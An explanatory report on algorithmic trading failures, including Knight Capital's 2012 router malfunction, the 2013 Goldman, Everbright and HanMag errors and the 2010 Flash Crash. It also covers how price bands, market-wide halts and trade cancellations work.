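Knight's 4 million executions averaged nearly 19,000 for each of the 212 parent orders. The average execution was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of single orders would not have helped. The SEC (2013) reported 4 million orders in its press release, but the settlement lists 4 million executions and gives the number of orders only as "millions".

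By the end, Knight held a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that stocks in which the firm built up large long positions rose by about 4 percent during the failure, those it sold short fell by about as much, and prices took a day to return. Knight had bought at prices that its own buying had raised and sold at prices that its own selling had lowered, and those prices reversed after it stopped. Trading costs for other institutions also stayed higher for more than a week.

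The eventual loss, spread over the 45 minutes, comes to

$460,000,000 ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $170,000 per second.

The gross position was $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion. If it built up at an even pace and all of it went into the 33 Account, the account grew by about $2.46 million a second. An automatic stop at its $2 million limit would then have taken effect in

$2,000,000 ÷ $2,460,000 per second ≈ 0.8 seconds.

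| Point at which trading stops | Time after the open | Gross position | Loss at the average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop at $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| Automatic stop at $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| Staff disconnect the router after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| Staff disconnect it after half an hour | 30 minutes | $4.4 billion | $307 million |
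| What happened | About 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The account certainly grew at an uneven pace. Removing the new code probably sped up the later part of the failure. If so, an early stop would have saved even more than the table shows. If the account had at first grown at only a tenth of the average pace, the $2 million stop would have triggered after about eight seconds. The losses are also approximate because Knight lost much of the money when it got rid of the shares, and a small position is usually cheaper to sell than a large one.

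A limit as low as $2 million might have been impractical, because the 33 Account received unmatched trades from several systems and a firm of Knight's size might have reached the limit on ordinary busy days. But a $100 million limit would still have stopped the router in under a minute and kept the loss to about 1.5 percent of the actual amount.

### Cancelled trades, the rescue and the penalty

The NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, where prices had moved at least 30 percent from the open. Knight had to keep nearly all of its other trades and sell or buy back the shares at a loss, which left it short of the capital that brokers must hold. Within a week, investors including the broker Jefferies, the investment firm Blackstone and the trading firm GETCO supplied $400 million in return for securities they could convert into nearly three-quarters of the company. Knight combined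 with GETCO on July 1, 2013, to form KCG Holdings.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what the failure had already cost the firm, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which had been in force for about a year when the router failed. The penalty also covered millions of short sales that Knight had mislabeled or made without arranging to borrow the shares.

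Large losses do not always lead firms to examine their controls. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk was still using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and it lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

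### Were people too slow, or were controls missing?

*Illusion of Control* cites Knight's collapse to support its argument that people cannot keep up with fast markets. *Knight Capital Group*, a commentary from the business school INSEAD, similarly argues that the systems were so fast that there was little time to intervene, even though NYSE officials on the trading floor noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was their source.

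Nobody could have reviewed 1,480 executions a second, but Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without judging each trade. They noticed the problem almost immediately, then spent nearly all of the 45 minutes diagnosing it and deciding to stop. If losses accrued at a constant rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have avoided almost 90 percent of them.

Preparation alone may not make people that quick. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, studied Tyler Capital, a London high-frequency firm that took unusual care over reliability. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables the firm used to monitor its trading in Chicago. Its algorithm, on a server beside the exchange, kept running. An automatic alert started a prepared procedure that took almost 30 minutes. The head of trading, who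 led it, tried the exchange's slower monitoring tool, judged it inadequate and used the kill switch.

Tyler Capital was not losing money, and Min and Borch expect most firms to respond much faster to a critical failure. At Knight's average rate of loss, though, half an hour would have cost about $307 million. Min and Borch conclude that even a very careful organization may need extensive automatic controls to back up its staff.

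The SEC, by contrast, attributed the loss to missing controls, several of which would have been inexpensive. A second technician could have checked the installation. Knight could have retested Power Peg in 2005 or included the error emails in its monitoring. The router could have compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered it. This check on running totals would have stopped Power Peg as soon as a parent order was complete. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, also lists the failure to generate automatic alerts and the reliance on people to watch the firm's exposure.

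In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), John Allspaw, an engineer who ran large web systems, argued that the SEC had compared Knight's conduct with the agency's rules, as a regulator should, but had not explained why the staff's actions made sense to them at the time. The technician believed that all eight servers had the new code, and an investigator would need to know why he believed it. Allspaw also asked whether staff had received such emails before and had reason to trust them. He found the return to the old code unsurprising. A missed warning looks obvious once the outcome is known, but most firms ignore many similar messages every day without harm.

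A reader who signed as "JC" replied that this judgment did not depend on hindsight, because the SEC had required limits on capital at the point of market access well before the accident. Allspaw answered that the rule was far from exact, since it called for "appropriate" thresholds and ten trading firms would define "appropriate" in ten different ways.

Allspaw's objection is persuasive for the emails, the return to the old code and perhaps the missed server, but much weaker for the capital limit. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic link between its orders and any firm-wide threshold more than a year after the rule first took effect, not that it had chosen a poor threshold. Knight also knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

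An automatic limit on the total position would also have worked without anyone knowing about the flag, the counter or the eighth server. A second technician would have prevented this fault but not, for example, one in the new code. Min and Borch apply the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to automated markets. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where one part's failure quickly spreads to others. If Perrow is right, firms will not foresee every combination of faults, so they need some controls that work even for faults they did not foresee.

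When the Market Access Rule came in, Knight's compliance staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS, the firm's order router, malfunctioned. In March 2012, after receiving a report with assurances from eight senior employees, the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, which had no effect on the router.

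The trading was so fast that only an automatic limit could have prevented almost the whole loss, but its speed does not explain why it lasted 45 minutes. Even without an automatic limit, a written rule requiring staff to disconnect first and diagnose afterward could have prevented most of the loss.

### Three failures in 2013

Goldman Sachs had an automatic stop of the kind that Knight's router lacked, but an employee overrode it. On August 20, 2013, a configuration error turned indications of interest in options, which should have stayed inside the firm, into live orders priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour (SEC, 2015). Automatic blocks stopped outgoing messages whenever the rate got too high. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, an employee in the Mission Control monitoring unit repeatedly lifted the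 blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterward.

The employee believed he had the authority and that nobody had objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) adds that Goldman had switched to a new system the day before without telling Mission Control. The unit therefore had less reason to suspect that a burst of messages was a fault. Goldman lost about $38 million, but could have lost $500 million if exchanges had not cancelled many trades or adjusted their prices. It paid a $7 million penalty.

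The SEC also found that Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic cutoff at its capital threshold. Neither weakness contributed to the options error, but a fault that built up positions at Knight's average pace could have reached $4.4 billion between two calculations.

Four days before Goldman's error, a trading system at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities generated 26,082 unintended buy orders within two seconds, according to a Caixin report quoted in Investing in Chinese Stocks' *Attack of the Trading Machines* (2013). China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013) reported that the orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan, that Everbright completed 7.27 billion yuan of them, and that the Shanghai Composite Index rose 5.96 percent within three minutes. The exchange accepted all the orders because each complied with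 its limits on price and quantity, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*.

Everbright's traders noticed the fault but had no working switch, so they pulled out the network cable and the power cord, according to Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013). The exchange called the firm's managers at 11:07, two minutes after the surge began, but they were either out of the office or did not know enough to explain it. Everbright did not announce the error until 14:19. The exchange let the trades stand. FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine* reported that China's securities regulator fined the firm 523 million yuan, about $85 million, and criticized it for hedging its position after the mistake.

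HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, is the best example of a failure that happened too fast for people to stop. On December 12, 2013, an employee setting up its options software entered a formula that divided the number of remaining days by 0 instead of 365. Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* reports that, for one option, sellers in the market were asking 34.55 points and buyers were bidding 32.5, but HanMag's software offered to buy it at 62.65 or sell it at 0.51. The software had no upper limit on its bids or lower limit on its offers.

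HanMag lost 46.2 billion won, about $43 million, in 143 seconds, and it had only 20 billion won of equity, according to Song (2014), in *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*. At an even pace, the loss exceeded the firm's equity after

20 billion won ÷ (46.2 billion won ÷ 143 seconds) ≈ 62 seconds.

According to BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*, HanMag shut down its system 143 seconds after the first mistaken order. That was almost 19 times as fast as Knight, but HanMag still went bankrupt. A rule to disconnect at once might have saved a large firm in the same position, but a firm this small needed a price limit that took effect before anyone had to respond. Most of the firms that profited from the error returned the money. One hedge fund kept about 36 billion won, and South Korea's Supreme Court upheld its trades in April 2023.

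## The 2010 Flash Crash and failures that arise between firms

Knight, Everbright and HanMag each lost money through a fault in one firm's own systems. A market can also fail while every firm's software works as designed, because each firm's orders change the prices that other firms' software responds to. The best-studied case is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explains the fall, and the official account does not depend on a broken system at any firm.

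### How a price fall can feed itself

Suppose that 20 firms hold the same shares, and each has a rule to sell $10 million of them for every 1 percent that the price falls. The rule is sensible for each firm because it limits losses. Together, the firms sell $200 million for each 1 percent fall. Suppose also that there are enough buyers that $100 million of sales lowers the price by only 0.25 percent.

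If the price falls by 1 percent for any reason, the firms sell $200 million, which lowers it by another 0.5 percent. They then sell $100 million more, which lowers it by 0.25 percent, and so on. Each fall is the previous one multiplied by

g = sales triggered by a 1 percent fall × further fall per dollar sold = $200 million × (0.25 ÷ $100 million) = 0.5.

When g is below 1, the falls shrink, and their total approaches the first fall divided by (1 − g), which is 2 percent in this example. Now suppose nervous buyers withdraw more than half of their bids, so that $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.6 percent. The firms' rules haven't changed, but g is now 1.2, so each fall is larger than the last.

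| | Many buyers, g = 0.5 | Few buyers, g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First fall | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| After first round of sales | 0.50% | 1.20% |
| After second round | 0.25% | 1.44% |
| After third round | 0.13% | 1.73% |
| After fourth round | 0.06% | 2.07% |
| Total so far | 1.94% | 7.44% |

In the second case, each firm has sold about $54 million, which may be well within its limits. The fall ends when the firms have nothing left to sell or when the low price attracts new buyers. Investors have time to notice the bargain if each round takes an hour, but if each takes a tenth of a second, all four rounds are over before most people realize anything is wrong.

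A trading pause helps if buyers use it to restore their bids, which lowers g, but makes things worse if they use it to cancel the bids they have left.

### May 6, 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, released joint findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of this account. The two are not fully independent, because the staffs drew on an early version of the study and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

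The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on CME, the Chicago exchange. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, after hours of falling prices and thinning bids, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

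The staffs noted that the same seller had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. On that occasion, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes on May 6.

High-frequency firms and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, but because they keep their positions small, they soon wanted to sell and increasingly sold to each other. In 14 seconds just before the low, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the volume, while their combined position grew by only about 200.

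This trading mattered because the seller's algorithm used volume to set its pace. Heavy volume usually means the market can easily absorb a large order, but much of this volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within a minute. These trades add m contracts to the volume, so the algorithm sells 0.09 × m more in the next minute. If m is 5, each contract sold leads to 0.45 of another, and the effect dies out. It could sustain itself only if m were above 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. The volume rule therefore probably sped up the selling but was not enough to sustain it alone.

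By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the waiting bids had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

The selling spread to the share market through arbitrage, the practice of buying something where it is cheap and selling a near-equivalent where it is more expensive. Arbitrageurs bought the falling futures and sold either the shares in the index or an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds them. Each trade was sound for the firm that made it, and each moved some of the selling pressure from Chicago to the share exchanges.

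At 2:45:28 CME's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange's Stop Logic does this when the next trades would move the price beyond a set range, at the time six index points in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling because the pause applied only to futures. Orders to sell at any price found few genuine bids, and computers following their rules matched some of them with stub quotes, which are bids or offers so far from the market price that nobody expects them to trade. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded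 at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 prices.

### Did the pause end the fall?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause produced the rally by giving traders time to supply bids. The timing supports this explanation. Few people could have reassessed the market in five seconds, but software could have entered thousands of orders.

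Aldrich and colleagues found another change at almost the same moment. Public reports of trades in SPY, the largest ETF on the S&P 500, had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterward. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not tell which prices were current, and returned once they could. The delays could equally have been a result of the heavy trading, and the researchers called this part of their work "preliminary and tenuous". The pause may also have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The order of events in a single crash is not enough to show whether the pause caused the recovery, and CME had an interest in finding that it did.

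### Was one large order enough?

Reuters obtained a document identifying the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. According to CNNMoney (2010), the firm replied that it was a "bona fide hedger" and one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract. The CFTC's chairman had told Congress that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before.

CME Group defended the order by noting that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume. It also said that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The last point agrees with the joint findings, which put sales during the fall at 35,000 contracts, or 47 percent of the order. The seller's share may have been below 5 percent partly because the algorithm targeted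 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, that target would equal only 4.5 percent of the new volume.

Share of total volume is a poor measure of pressure on prices, though, because a firm that buys and sells 1,000 contracts within seconds trades 2,000 contracts without changing net demand. Kirilenko and colleagues could measure net demand because they had CME's audit trail, which records the account on each side of every trade. From 2:32 until the pause, the accounts that were net sellers over the day ("Fundamental Sellers") sold 33,944 more contracts than the net buyers bought. Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000 in the same period. Its order was small relative to total volume but about as large as the gap between longer-term sellers and buyers. Other sellers also contributed to that gap, so the similarity does not prove that the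 market would have stayed stable without Waddell & Reed's order.

Fast traders could not have filled the gap. The study sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Among the accounts that usually kept their positions small, it classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied.

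Kirilenko and colleagues then compared the fast traders' positions with prices second by second. While prices fell on May 6, they found almost no statistically significant change from the pattern of the previous three days. Slower market makers did change their pattern. This counts against the idea that high-frequency software malfunctioned or switched to special crash behavior, but trading that is profitable on an ordinary day can do more damage when few bids are left. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further. Even on the earlier days, they had tended to sell just before the price fell. They made 55 percent of the sales that took the last waiting bids before a downward step, compared with 34 percent of sales to waiting bids at other times.

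The audit trail contains only completed trades, so it cannot show which firms cancelled their bids. The researchers also avoided causal claims, because positions and prices affect each other.

Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash*. They found suggestive evidence that arbitrage between futures and shares broke down, which would have left a seller in Chicago dependent on the buyers there. This fits the joint findings if arbitrageurs first carried the selling into the share market and then stopped. Using data from the seller, Waddell & Reed, they also found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once. The data vendor Nanex had argued that the seller never used such orders. Yueshen still wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause of the crash was not understood.

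### The charges against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to it. The charges included spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his software kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini order book, at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where other traders could see them but would rarely fill them. On May 6 it ran for more than two hours, with close to $200 million of orders. Prosecutors said that these made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book, according to BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*.

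Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud in November 2016 (Morris, 2016, *British "Flash Crash" Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud in U.S*). The plea is good evidence that he manipulated prices but weak evidence about what caused the crash. The CFTC claimed only that his orders contributed to an imbalance that "contributed to market conditions" that led to the crash. A commentary in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* objected that everyone in a market contributes to one side of the order book or the other.

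The timing also fits poorly with the stronger claim. According to the criminal complaint, the software ran until 1:40 p.m., apparently Chicago time (2:40 in New York). The steepest fall began a minute or two later. Yet the CFTC's civil complaint (2015) stated that prices typically rebounded when Sarao turned the software off. If his orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have helped it recover.

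Aldrich and colleagues tested the mechanism using every change in the visible order book. They found that imbalances far from the best price had little or no relationship with later prices, and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They could not rule out that some firm's algorithm had stopped buying in response to those distant orders, because nobody outside the firms knew how the algorithms worked. Waddell & Reed's order, which was about twenty times larger than Sarao's and did trade, is a better-supported cause.

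After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the joint findings, in which the chain of events begins with a sale of futures.

### August 2007: the same problem over several days

A failure between firms does not need millisecond trading. In August 2007, several funds that chose shares with quantitative models suffered sudden losses at the same time. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo attributed these to one or more large funds that had to sell their holdings quickly, which led to losses at independently managed funds with similar portfolios. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), who summarize the study in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, treat the episode as a precedent for AI trading agents trained on the same public data.

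These funds typically bought shares that scored well in their models and sold short shares that scored badly. For example, a fund with $500 million of capital might own $1 billion of shares and have another $1 billion sold short. If a rival closes the same positions, it might push the shares the fund owns down by 2 percent and the shares it has sold short up by 2 percent. The fund then loses $20 million on each side, or 8 percent of its capital in total, and may have to cut its own positions, which causes losses at a third fund. The market as a whole hardly moves, because the purchases offset the sales.

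Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' actual positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of this kind. It lost nearly 7 percent over three days and regained most of the loss on the fourth. The quick recovery fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies, but this evidence is indirect.

The managers had days to think and could have reviewed every trade. That would not have solved the problem, because cutting a losing position was reasonable for each fund, and no manager knew how many others were about to do the same.

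### Price spikes too fast for people

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for much faster events in US share prices from 2006 to early 2011. They counted moves of more than 0.8 percent that took less than 1.5 seconds and contained at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520 such spikes and crashes, or about 14 per trading day across the market. The pattern of their sizes changed for events shorter than about a second. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, where many algorithms crowd into the same few strategies.

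The count is good evidence that prices often move sharply and stop before anyone can intervene. It is much weaker evidence of interaction between algorithms, because price records do not show who traded. In a thinly traded share, one large order can produce ten downward steps on its own by taking the bids at ten successive prices. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined similar events from the four most volatile months of the same period and attributed them mainly to intermarket sweep orders, which traders use to take the available shares on several exchanges at once. If they are right, many of the spikes were each caused by a single firm trying to trade quickly, and a pre-trade limit at that firm could have prevented the spike.

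### What one firm's monitoring can detect

Waddell & Reed's staff could have seen that their algorithm was selling on schedule while the price fell by several percent within minutes, which was enough information to stop it. A limit on price or on the speed of selling would have stopped it automatically, and neither requires knowledge of other firms. But the staff could not see how much of the volume came from fast firms passing contracts to each other, because CME's public data do not identify traders. The fast firms could see the bids disappearing, but according to CME Group they, like the rest of the market, did not know the total size of Waddell & Reed's order. Their own positions stayed within the usual range.

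In the earlier example, each of the 20 firms can measure its own sales and the market's fall, but it cannot calculate g, which depends on the other 19 firms' rules and on bids that traders may cancel at any moment. A firm can test its algorithm in a simulated market where others sell at the same time, but it has to guess what they would do.

A firm's safety controls can make such a fall worse. Suppose several market makers have automatic stops that cancel all their orders when prices move by 3 percent. Each stop protects its owner from trading in a market it does not understand, but if they all go off together, the bids vanish and g rises. Nautilus compared modern markets to a nuclear power plant in this respect, and its description matches Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

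Regulators can reconstruct a flash crash from every firm's records, but their joint findings on the 2010 crash took almost five months. An exchange can act within seconds, as CME did, because it sees all the orders in its own market. But CME had no power to pause the shares that were still falling in New York, and closing this gap was a main purpose of the rules that US regulators adopted after 2010.

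## Circuit breakers and trade cancellations

A circuit breaker is a market rule that automatically pauses or limits trading when prices move too far. CME's futures had one on May 6, 2010, but no rule common to all exchanges stopped individual stocks from falling to a cent. US exchanges have since set price bands for individual stocks and lowered the thresholds at which trading halts across the whole market. They have also narrowed their power to cancel trades.

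### Price bands on a single share

The LULD Plan, short for "limit up-limit down", is an agreement among the US exchanges and FINRA. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019. It forbids trades outside a band around a share's recent price:

lower band = R × (1 − k)

upper band = R × (1 + k)

R is the reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, k is 5 percent if the share belongs to the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index, and 10 percent for most others. The 5 percent bands double for the last 25 minutes of the trading day. Two central data processors calculate the bands. They change the reference price only if the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent, and they wait at least 30 seconds between changes.

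With k at 5 percent and a reference price of $40, a share can trade between $38 and $42. Suppose bad news arrives, sellers cut their best offer to $38, and nobody bids more than $37.50. That bid is outside the band, so no one can sell to it. The share enters a "limit state", and traders have 15 seconds to buy or cancel everything on offer at $38. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange. It then reopens the share with an auction at the price where the most shares can change hands:

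| Possible price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38.50 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| $37.50 | 14,000 | 24,000 | 14,000 |
| $37.00 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| $36.50 | 28,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The share reopens at $37, below the old band, and the new band runs from $35.15 to $38.85. Price bands therefore slow a fall without limiting how far the price can eventually drop.

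### Halts for the whole market

A separate rule halts trading in all US shares and on options exchanges when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close. The 7 and 13 percent thresholds each stop trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day.

The exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent in one day. The thresholds were set in points, so unlike percentage thresholds, they represented smaller relative declines as the market rose. The upper threshold of 550 points equaled about 8.5 percent when the exchanges set it in early 1997. That October, a fall of 554 points, by then 7.2 percent, closed the market, according to the NYSE's account in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*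 (2021).

### Pauses in Europe and in futures

MiFID II requires each EU exchange to be able to halt or limit trading when prices move sharply, but the exchanges choose their own thresholds and no rule halts trading on all of them together. They usually use a volatility interruption, which suspends continuous trading in a share and opens a short auction when the next trade would fall outside a permitted price range. The London Stock Exchange works similarly. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) used differences in the length of its auctions to study their effects. A share can be in an auction on one European exchange while it still trades on another, but US rules prevent this. A 2024 amendment to MiFID II directs ESMA to draft common principles for designing these mechanisms.

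Futures markets have their own pauses, such as CME's five-second stop in 2010. CME also limits how far share-index futures may fall overnight, but this is not a full halt because traders can still trade at or above the limit price. In October 2020 CME widened the limit from 5 to 7 percent, matching the first threshold for shares.

### What a pause does, and who decides

A pause stops software from reacting to trades that other software has just made. In the earlier example of 20 firms that sell after every 1 percent fall, no fall can set off another round of sales during a five-minute pause. People can use the time to find out whether the cause is real news, a mistaken order or a broken data feed. The auction then matches buyers and sellers at one price. A fund that would not risk bidding into a collapsing order book may bid in the auction, because it will pay no more than any other buyer.

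Software carries out most of the steps, but people keep some of the more difficult ones.

| Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Set the bands and refuse trades outside them | Software |
| Pause a share after 15 seconds in a limit state | Software, under a fixed rule |
| Pause a share when its best bid or offer is outside the band but it is not in a limit state | The listing exchange, which may choose not to |
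| Halt all shares at 7, 13 or 20 percent | Software, under a fixed rule |
| Halt CME's share-index futures at the same time | CME staff |
| Decide what to bid in the reopening auction | Traders and their software |
| Cancel trades at erroneous prices | Exchange officials, within narrow rules |

### The four halts of March 2020

The 7 percent threshold had its first real test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

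| Date | Time of the halt | After trading resumed | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell again | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell again | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | Down 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | Down 5.2% |

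More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time each day. Exchange staff had opened a conference call with regulators and other markets before the threshold was reached. CME did not subscribe to the share markets' data feeds, so its staff listened for the announcement on the call and then halted futures by hand, about a minute late. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 futures and related options during these delays. CME let those trades stand, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts, so an investor who had hedged a trade on one market with a trade on the other could have been left with only one of the two.

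A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quotes became steadier. The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, also found that selling pressure eased once trading resumed. Exchanges have an interest in finding that their own rules worked. More importantly, nobody can observe the same four days without halts, and prices may steady after a steep fall anyway. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and thought the market would probably have coped without stopping.

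There is good evidence that the circuit breaker worked and did no obvious damage, but weaker evidence that it was necessary. On March 16, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its shares had begun trading on their main exchange, so the halt mainly delayed the opening by 15 minutes.

Single-share pauses were far more common than market-wide halts. In March 2020 more than 28 percent of shares listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq had at least one, compared with 1.4 percent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Some exchanges limited how far a fund's reopening price could move and extended the pause if orders did not balance within that range. Funds reopened this way after the market-wide halts were less likely to be paused again soon afterward.

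### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Traders who expect a trading halt to lock them into their positions have a reason to sell before it starts. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, used a theoretical model to show that halts can make prices more volatile by causing people to trade earlier. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold that triggers a halt seems to pull the price toward it.

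If a halt has probability p and being unable to trade during it would cost an investor c percent of the holding, the investor will accept a price up to p × c percent lower in order to sell now. If c is 2 and the chance of a halt is 10 percent, the largest discount the investor will accept is 0.2 percent. If the market falls and the chance rises to 80 percent, that discount rises to 1.6 percent. Selling at that discount pushes the price lower still, which makes the halt more likely.

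In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a full model of this kind and compared the same market with and without a halt. In the model, the halt generally lowered prices and made them much more volatile near the threshold. They then examined trades in E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020. Consistent with the model, volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the index neared a threshold.

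Other evidence goes against a magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the level that would trigger an interruption, whether or not traders knew where that level was. WFE also found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020. Both sets of results may be right. A volatility interruption in one share is brief and leaves the rest of the market open, so being caught in it does traders little harm, whereas a market-wide halt leaves them with few ways to hedge. It is also hard to establish cause and effect from the futures evidence, because days on which an index comes close to a 7 percent fall are exceptionally volatile with or without a circuit breaker. Researchers can remove the halt from the model and leave everything else unchanged, but they cannot do this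 with the data.

China's experience is the best case for a magnet effect, though its circuit breaker lasted only four trading days. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt if the market fell 5 percent and a close for the day if it fell 7 percent. The market hit both thresholds on January 4 and again on January 7, when the entire session, including the pause, lasted about half an hour. Regulators then suspended the scheme. The 5 percent threshold was low for a market as volatile as China's. Once trading resumed after the halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell quickly.

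Chen recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets, and rules that look for direct signs of disorder as well as price falls. Such signs might include vanishing bids or a fund trading far below the value of its holdings. But traders could then no longer work out in advance when the market would stop, and someone might have to make the judgment during a crash. Winkelmann (2025), who also used E-mini data, describes a related trade-off in which simple rules are easy to understand but can keep real news from reaching prices.

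### Cancelling trades after the event

Before price bands existed, exchanges dealt with absurd prices mainly by cancelling the trades afterward as "clearly erroneous". After the 2010 crash, they cancelled trades at least 60 percent away from the price at 2:40 p.m., a limit they chose only afterward. A buyer at 61 percent below that price therefore lost shares that a buyer at 59 percent below would have kept.

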